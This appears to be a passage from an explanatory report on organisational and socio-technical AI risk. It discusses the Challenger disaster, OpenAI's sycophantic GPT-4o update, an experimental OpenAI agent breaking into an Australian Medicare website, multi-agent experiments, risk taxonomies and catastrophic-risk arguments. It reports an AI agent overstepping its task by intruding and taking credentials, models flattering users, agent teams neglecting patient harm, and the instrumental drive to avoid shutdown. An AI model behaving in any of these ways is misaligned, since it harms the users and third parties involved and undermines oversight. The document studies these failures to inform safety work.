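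Engineers had recorded O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who wrote the best-known study of the disaster, called this the "normalization of deviance". People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the violation becomes normal. In Vaughan's view, the managers were competent and sincerely believed that the launch was safe, because their organisation had given them reasons to believe it for years.

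Those reasons were weak. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. A run of 24 successes would happen 79% of the time if each flight had a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and still 38% of the time if the chance were 1 in 25. The record was therefore poor evidence for telling a risk that NASA might have accepted from one four times as high. It was even poorer evidence about a launch in unusually cold weather.

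The schedule made this worse, since the launch had already slipped several times. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but gradually this had changed so that anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers could show good reason to worry about the O-rings, but they could not prove that the O-rings would fail.

These engineers spoke up freely and repeatedly, so welcoming dissent would not have been enough. Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissenters also need protected channels and a real ability to change the decision. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect because the others could tell the objections weren't sincere.

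### How AI development differs

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. Companies are under pressure to release models quickly, and each release that passes without catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve. Safety staff may be unable to get their concerns to decision-makers. Developers also write and enforce many of their own safety rules, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft.

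The comparison has several weaknesses, some of which Barkett and colleagues acknowledge. They chose three disasters, but many organisations with tight schedules and overconfident managers never have one, so the cases can show how drift leads to an accident but not how often it does. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in five industries, including oil and gas, rail and healthcare. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA or Boeing, but the review still doesn't show how many drifting organisations come to harm.

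Engineers could remove an O-ring from a shuttle booster and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd answer is a warning sign or normal behaviour. NASA also had established procedures, while AI developers are still working out theirs. This makes deviations harder to identify, and whatever most companies do can easily become the standard. Past success is also weaker evidence of safety for AI, because shuttle flights used broadly the same design, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

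Other differences favour AI. Companies can withdraw a model within a day if it runs on their own servers, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Most of a model's failures are small enough to learn from, while a nuclear plant's operators may see no small failure before a large one. AI companies also employ large safety teams and talk about these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

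Outsiders can see that safety researchers have left leading AI companies and that companies have rewritten their safety policies, but this could reflect either drift or learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking what prompts the policy changes, which should mostly follow new safety findings if companies are learning, but events such as a competitor's release if they are drifting. Nobody has done this analysis yet, so the history of disasters is a better guide to what to look for in AI companies than to how likely they are to fail.

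### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what went wrong.

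The fault began in training, which OpenAI does partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

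When OpenAI tested the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem.

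OpenAI trusted good metrics over a vague worry and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and the company had just trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better in both training and testing. The industry's usual tests of hospital scores had the same weakness.

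The decision resembles the *Challenger* launch in that the people with doubts had to outweigh favourable evidence without a measurement to support them. But Thiokol's engineers had identified the part that might fail and the conditions in which it would, while OpenAI's testers had only a feeling. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a company's habits can let a fault through, especially since the company was describing its own mistake. But it doesn't mention a deadline or a competitor, so it isn't evidence that competition was to blame.

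Most of the changes OpenAI announced were organisational. It promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. Its blocking safety tests had previously focused mostly on harm by malicious users. It also promised to test for flattery before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even small updates. A better reward signal might have prevented this fault, but the new launch rules could also catch faults that nobody has thought to measure.

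### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The government learned of it in September. The agent should not have been able to break in, and OpenAI should have reported it much sooner, but these were separate failures with different remedies.

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the statistics, it found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare site, where it ran commands, retrieved internal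 files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

An experimental model broke into a system to answer a routine question. This was a technical failure, but two organisations contributed to it. One had decided to give the model internet access without the usual safeguards, and the other ran a website with a security flaw. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

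Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents released to parliament, which lets us divide the delay into parts.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site (10 September) | At least 29 days |
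| From the email to the prime minister's office learning of it | 9 days |

The first delay came from a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed its earlier training runs after another incident in July, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Better monitoring could have shortened this delay and perhaps stopped the agent during the attack. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach either, and Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

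OpenAI chose the second delay, and Kwon said it had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. That is understandable, but for about four weeks OpenAI had a record of a break-in at a government website whose operator didn't know about it. Even after the wait, OpenAI's email was inaccurate. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement on 28 September said that the model had retrieved some.

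The government was partly responsible for the last delay. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and Services Australia didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff then spent several days confirming the security hole before the news reached senior officials. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable.

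OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, and Kwon said it would now report incidents even when it had only partial information. It has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. But according to Nolan (2026), a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site in another incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters had reported it. This looks like the suppression of bad news that Kroll and colleagues describe, although a company that is slow to investigate and unsure whom to tell could behave the same way.

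### When competitors have weaker safeguards

Companies that worry about falling behind may be tempted to relax their safeguards, and some developers' safety policies allow for this. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Companies revise these policies often, so the clauses may have changed since.

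Such clauses make sense for some risks. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to give them, and it may lose customers and influence to the less careful company. But this reasoning holds only when one unsafe model can replace another. If agents sometimes break into websites by accident, two companies with poorly contained agents will cause more break-ins than one. The clauses also make companies depend on each other's caution, since a single careless release could give several competitors a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's conditions address some of this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

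Competition can also make products safer, because companies lose customers when their products are unreliable. Kroll and colleagues describe how large technology companies keep their services running by agreeing in advance how much failure they will accept. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes a month. Once it has used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features until the service is more stable, and managers who want to overrule them have to explain why. This works because the company's leaders have already decided that a reputation for reliability is worth releasing features more slowly. Competition for staff may help too, since leading AI researchers can choose where to work, and some leave companies they think aren't serious about safety.

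This argument is strongest when the people harmed are customers who can see the problem and go elsewhere. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to withdraw the flattering model once its faults were obvious. But users in the A/B test had liked it, so customers' preferences had also helped get it released. The argument hardly applies to the Medicare breach, because Services Australia was a bystander that didn't know anything had happened and couldn't have punished OpenAI by switching to a competitor.

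### Teams of AI agents

Some organisational failures happen without competition or ambition. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In each team, one project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose between missing cases and overspending. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even software that never treated a patient without sepsis would have had to treat 27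 people to catch 95% of cases, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient.

Teams generally missed more cases than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Someone who had tested only single agents could not have predicted either result.

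Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to deal with a problem when somebody else might. They used another model to review the transcripts of each run, and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In the sepsis task, controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the behaviours caused the difference, and the model reviewing the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run. In the news task, the link was clear for only one of the five models.

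The researchers then tested ways to make the teams safer. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task, but it did not reliably help either. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work. The lead made teams more likely to test their software and fix problems, while the document seemed to work mainly by making the agents more cautious.

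These results cover only Anthropic's models, on tasks designed to force a conflict between safety and another goal. Success also meant behaving like a single agent, which isn't always the right standard. But even without careers or competitors to worry about, the agents ignored problems outside their own part once the work was divided, perhaps because developers train models to stay within their instructions. The remedy fits Kroll and colleagues' finding that organisations that run dangerous technology safely spread safety duties widely but make it clear who decides. It was easier to apply in the experiment than at NASA, because no manager was under pressure to overrule the safety lead.

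## How are AI risks sorted by time, likelihood, reach and severity?

The harms described so far range from one child's wrong dose to a break-in at a government website. Nobody can tackle all these risks at once, so people need a way to compare them. NIST describes risks as long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localised, and high- or low-impact.

NIST's summary lists these four properties without defining them, but they can be given workable definitions. Time is how soon the harm would arrive. Probability is how likely it is within a stated period. The period matters because an accident with a 1% chance each year has about a 40% chance over 50 years. A risk is systemic if the harm would spread through connected people, organisations or markets, and localised if it would stay where it began. Impact is how bad the event would be, counting everyone it hurts.

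| Risk | Time | Probability | Reach | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot sends a healthy user to the doctor | Short | High | Localised | Low |
| An outage at an AI provider interrupts work at thousands of companies for an hour | Short | High | Systemic | Low |
| People who write with AI gradually start to sound alike | Long | High | Systemic | Low |
| Social media algorithms gradually polarise a country | Long | High | Systemic | High |
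| AI surveillance helps turn a democracy into a lasting dictatorship | Long | Low | Systemic | High |
| A mistake in an AI-run power grid blacks out a country | Short | Low | Systemic | High |

The social media and power grid examples come from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025). The ratings are rough judgements, and people would dispute some of them.

Each risk in the table differs from the one above it in exactly one column, and every column changes at least once. A risk's position on three of the contrasts therefore doesn't determine its position on the fourth. The contrasts are still related in practice, because widespread harm usually adds up to more and people tend to fix severe harms that keep happening. But there are many exceptions. For example, an explosion at a hydrogen refuelling station would be localised and severe.

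Ratings of "high" and "low" also depend on who is judging. No hospital would call an overdose that kills one child low-impact, even though it is a small event compared with a national blackout.

### Sorting by cause and by type of harm

The four contrasts leave out what causes a risk and what kind of harm it does. The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records both. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe how they collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them in two ways. One asks about causes:

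| Question | Share of the risks they could classify |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes it? | AI 42%, people 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is it intentional? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear for the rest |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

The other divides risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, people's relationships with AI, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems themselves.

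The percentages are based on entries in published frameworks, so they reflect what writers worry about and may have little to do with how often harm occurs. The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect each other. Its main use is finding gaps in coverage. The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and just 7% of frameworks mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with each other.

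The classification by cause fits socio-technical risks badly. The unfairness of the American hospital score, for example, came from a developer's choice before deployment and from hospitals' use of the model afterwards. Anyone entering this case in the database would have to pick one cause and one time, or choose "other". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI together, and say the frameworks they drew on rarely said so explicitly.

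The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts AI risks into three categories. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* describes malicious use as intentionally using AI to do harm, malfunctions as failures of the AI system, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread use. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks.

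This scheme helps decide who should respond, since police can act against criminals but can do little about unemployment. It is less helpful when one event fits two categories. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website was malfunctioning, but the website's operator had to treat it as an attack. The Safety Report covers only emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI, so it largely leaves out specialised systems like the hospital score and Amsterdam's Smart Check.

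### Misuse, accidents and structure

Before 2019, policy analysts mostly divided AI risks into intentional misuse and accidental failures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division misses risks that arise even when nobody misuses AI and it works as intended. Suppose AI makes it much easier to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A country that fears losing its submarines in a surprise attack might keep its other missiles ready to launch at shorter notice, which makes an accidental war more likely.

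They called for a "structural" perspective, which looks at how AI changes the situation people are in and how that situation shapes AI in turn. An analyst would ask, for example, whether a new system makes competition more like a winner-take-all race, or lets a company gain by putting the public at risk. Kilian (2024) later developed structural risk into a framework of its own in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, arguing that these risks both arise from socio-technical structures and help form them.

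Asking about the structural causes of every risk works better than treating structural risk as a third category alongside misuse and accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, but competition with Airbus was among their causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category could be limited to risks where structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would then be vague. A category that included every risk with some structural cause would include nearly everything.

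### What "systemic" means

"Systemic risk" may mean different things to a banker, a European regulator and an AI researcher. Darius and colleagues trace the term to finance, where it refers to the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. The Safety Report uses it much more broadly and counts gradual job losses as systemic, even without a financial collapse.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). A model can therefore pose systemic risk in the legal sense before anybody has used it. The Act's separate "high-risk" label depends mostly on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk whatever the size of the model inside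 it.

These differences can cause confusion. If every employer in a city used the same small model to reject applicants, the harm would be systemic in NIST's sense, since applicants would face it at one employer after another, but the model would probably be far too small to count as systemic under the Act.

### How a localised risk becomes systemic

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same system and it judges each applicant the same way every time, the chance is 1 in 10.

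The total number of errors doesn't change. If 100,000 qualified people apply to all five employers, they receive 50,000 wrongful rejections either way.

| | Independent errors | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one | About 41,000 | 10,000 |
| People rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

When employers share a system, fewer people are wrongly rejected, but those who are get rejected by every employer that uses it. An auditor who checked each employer separately would find the same 10% error rate whether or not they shared a system.

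This can happen even if employers' systems only partly overlap. If their systems always agree about one applicant in five and err independently about the rest, the chance that all five employers reject a qualified applicant is about 1 in 50. That is 2,000 times as high as it would be if all their errors were independent.

Language models share many of their errors, even when different companies made them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company tended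 to agree more, but so did more accurate models, regardless of which company made them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. As Kim and colleagues point out, some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may reasonably choose them. But the finding is evidence against the hope that models will make more varied mistakes as they improve.

The researchers also had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If all 20 employers had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same people and excluded the other 75%. When they used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, still far more than the roughly 0.3% expected if each employer had chosen independently at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so 20% is not an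 estimate of wrongful exclusion.

Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which each employer had one job to fill and went further down its list if an applicant preferred another offer. When all employers used one model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Sending out more applications also mattered less. Applicants who applied to 30 employers were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. This helps people who can't spend weeks applying for jobs. But employers were worse at hiring the best applicants when they all used one model, and a person whom that model underrates would be at a disadvantage with every employer.

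### When agents share a resource

Risks can also become systemic when AI systems act separately. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person but had to share something, unlike the teams with a safety lead described earlier, whose agents all worked on one project.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all the jobs. In another, programmers' agents competed to get bug fixes into a release before the deadline. In a third, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant rebooking someone else's routine appointment. The study compared these groups of agents with a single coordinating agent that served everyone.

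| | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release (share of best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic (both patients booked successfully) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request, such as eating early because of medication, about twice as often as the separate agents did.

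The reasons varied. With the computing budget, larger groups contained more agents that did nothing. In groups of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10% in groups of 16. GPT-5.6 and Qwen agents had the opposite problem and often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking. With group bookings, someone nearly always told the ordering agent about the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message arrived.

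The remedies that worked also varied. Once all the clinic's agents had firmer instructions about booking urgent patients, they did better than the coordinator had. For group bookings, the researchers reran failed attempts with a software check that stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. With the check, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with about 46% when they were rerun without it. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order hardly helped, although a lead agent had helped a lot with the computing budget.

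The coordinator had the advantage of seeing everyone's requests at once, and agents that belong to strangers often won't have a coordinator. The losses also stayed within each group, so the study shows how agents can harm a group's interests, but not that the harm spreads further. In a related result, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working together behaved less ethically than single agents.

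Using a single system for everyone was harmful in the hiring example but helpful in these experiments. Job applicants benefit from several independent judgements because they need only one favourable judgement to get hired, while people sharing a calendar or a budget need decisions that fit together. Whether one system or many is safer therefore depends on what people use it for, so a test of the model can't determine which is safer.

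### Rare and severe risks

Suppose routine errors by AI systems kill 500 people a year, and there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 50 million. The disaster's expected toll is 5,000 deaths a year, ten times that of the routine errors, although in nearly every year it kills nobody. If the chance is really one in a million, its expected toll is 50, a tenth of that of the routine errors. (These figures are invented.)

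The ranking depends on whether the chance of a disaster is nearer to 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and we can't tell which from experience. Ten years without a disaster would be almost certain in both cases, so such a record is even weaker evidence than the space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the *Challenger* disaster. Routine errors are easier to manage because they are much easier to count, but that doesn't make them more important. NIST warns that failing to measure a risk doesn't imply that it is either high or low.

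One alternative is to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 about the repository's 24 types of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can change their answers over several rounds. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale.

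The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments take no further measures. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, both estimates fell to about 12%, the estimate for competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, and none fell below 5%.

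These figures are opinions, and the definition of catastrophe is broad. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, close to the values US government agencies use, a million deaths are 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Both sets of estimates could be right, since a $100 billion loss is far more likely than 800 million deaths.

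Saeri and colleagues caution against inferring from the 18 estimates that the experts think a catastrophe is probable, because the experts weren't asked about the combined chance and the risks are likely to be correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single estimate. Correlation makes the bad outcome less likely here, whereas it made it more likely in the example of the rejected applicants.

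Even when the estimates are this uncertain, rare disasters can't be ignored, since a small chance of 50 million deaths may matter more than anything else on the list. But ranking risks by probability multiplied by harm would put a far-fetched scenario first whenever somebody imagined enough victims. A sensible compromise is to check whether a priority holds across the plausible range of probabilities, and to fund research where it doesn't. Measures that also reduce common harms, such as monitoring agents and reporting incidents, are easier to justify because they are useful even if the disaster was never likely.

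A company can compensate the victims of a frequent, minor harm and then fix the product, but this doesn't work for harms larger than any company could pay for. Kierans and colleagues give the example of American nuclear power, where the law caps the industry's liability at the most insurance it can get, although an accident could cost far more. For risks like this, most of the safety work has to happen before any harm occurs. But acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for good evidence can leave people unprotected. The Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

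### Do long-term risks distract from present harms?

Many critics think that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the people AI is already hurting. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* criticizes a debate fixated on "science-fiction scenarios" while slower harms build up. The concern is reasonable because legislators and regulators have limited time, and the people police question after a false face recognition match are easier to identify than the victims of a disaster that may never happen. Companies may also prefer to discuss hypothetical future systems, because that makes their products sound powerful and doesn't require them to change anything today.

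People who worry about catastrophes reply that the two concerns often have the same causes and remedies. A company that rushes its releases is more likely to ship both a flattering chatbot and a dangerous agent, and independent safety staff could help stop either. They can also point out that risks don't stay in the long-term category. The Medicare breach would have sounded like science fiction a few years ago. NIST's framework treats both concerns as urgent, recommending that development and deployment stop when severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

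The best direct evidence concerns public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

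Experts, too, seem to worry about a range of risks rather than fixate on science fiction. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to choose their three biggest concerns for the next five years, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by the concentration of power and disinformation. Inequality, environmental harm and the concentration of power were among the five risks that experts thought had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical safety measures. Some slow social harms are therefore also catastrophic risks.

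Present harms can also lose attention for reasons that have more to do with politics than with worry about future AI. In July 2025, for example, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

Work on catastrophic risk can still compete with work on discrimination or consumer harm for money and staff. People can worry about both, but an inspector who spends a week testing whether a model can help build a weapon can't spend that week checking a hospital's software for bias, and neither test would find the other problem. The complaint would be much stronger if budgets showed that regulators had cut their work on discrimination or consumer harm to pay for work on catastrophic risk.

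## Does the argument hold for catastrophic risk from advanced AI?

The claim that AI risk depends on context would fail for a system that was about equally dangerous wherever people used it. Some of the best-known writers on AI believe that a very capable model with the wrong aims would be such a system. Others expect catastrophe to come through institutions, some think society can manage advanced AI much as it managed electricity, and some refuse to discuss danger from AI apart from a particular system. They disagree about whether dangerous behaviour depends on context, whether defences outside the model can keep pace, and whether people will still be able to correct a system that goes wrong.

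### A model that is dangerous anywhere

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom treat misalignment as mainly a technical problem. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out two ideas behind their view. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so greater intelligence alone won't make a system kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, because these usually help a system achieve its goal, whatever it is.

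Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears people no ill will, but it has reason to harm them because they might turn it off and because it could make their bodies into paperclips. In a similar story attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026 and did not take over any resources. This is only weak evidence against the argument, which is about systems that could defeat any attempt to stop them.

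On this view, good institutions can't make up for an AI having the wrong aims. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but the first system able to overpower its makers might leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Inspectors and emergency plans don't help much against a system that can anticipate them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that with anything like today's methods, a careful builder would do no better than a reckless one.

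If Yudkowsky is right, the last two factors in the formula probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability would be at their maximum in every deployment, so they couldn't help anyone tell a safe deployment from a dangerous one. But the probability would still depend on society, since somebody has to build the system, and competition between developers affects how soon they build it and how carefully they test it. The socio-technical argument would therefore fail only once such a system exists.

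The two theses support weaker conclusions than people sometimes draw from them. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent system could have terrible goals, but not that training is likely to produce one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a capable system needn't seek power just because power would often be useful. They divide the path to extinction into steps that each need their own evidence: a hazardous process must have real effects, spread widely, escape attempts to stop it, cause a disaster for civilisation, defeat recovery efforts, and have a permanent outcome.

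Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, though these matter a great deal. If each of the six steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 1.6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 53%. Yudkowsky's argument supports the higher figure because all the steps would have the same cause, a system working to get past each barrier.

Kasirzadeh notes that the paperclip story also assumes a society in which the system has access to power, finance and manufacturing. A defender of the story can reply that a capable enough system would get that access for itself. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare website gives this reply some support, because it was only looking for published statistics. But OpenAI had chosen to let it use the internet without the usual safeguards.

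### Losing control one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires no sudden jump in ability and no plot by AI systems. The paper gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests as well as they do. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these institutions also need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies need living believers, which has limited how destructive they can be.

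If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. Countries will face similar pressure from their rivals. As people earn less, they will have less influence as customers, workers and taxpayers. Suppose a hypothetical government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on people's work. A general strike threatens more than half its income. If AI takes over most of the work and that share falls to 5%, the government could ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens.

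Trying to fix one part of the problem may make another worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. People might stay prosperous but have little say in what happens. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

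Aligning each AI system with its user's wishes would not prevent this. Every system could do what its user asked while people as a whole lost control, and testers would find nothing wrong with any one model. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the socio-technical argument applies in its strongest form to at least one kind of catastrophe.

Their evidence is mostly historical analogy, and some of that history counts against their argument. They acknowledge that labour's share of US income has been stable for over a century, through several waves of automation. They think AI is different because it could compete with people at nearly all mental work, whereas earlier machines took over narrower tasks, so people could move to others. This is plausible but untested, because no economy has yet had AI that capable.

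### Damage that builds up

The catastrophe in Kasirzadeh's own "accumulative" hypothesis also starts gradually, but it ends in a sudden collapse. Smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes failures that spread from one system to another.

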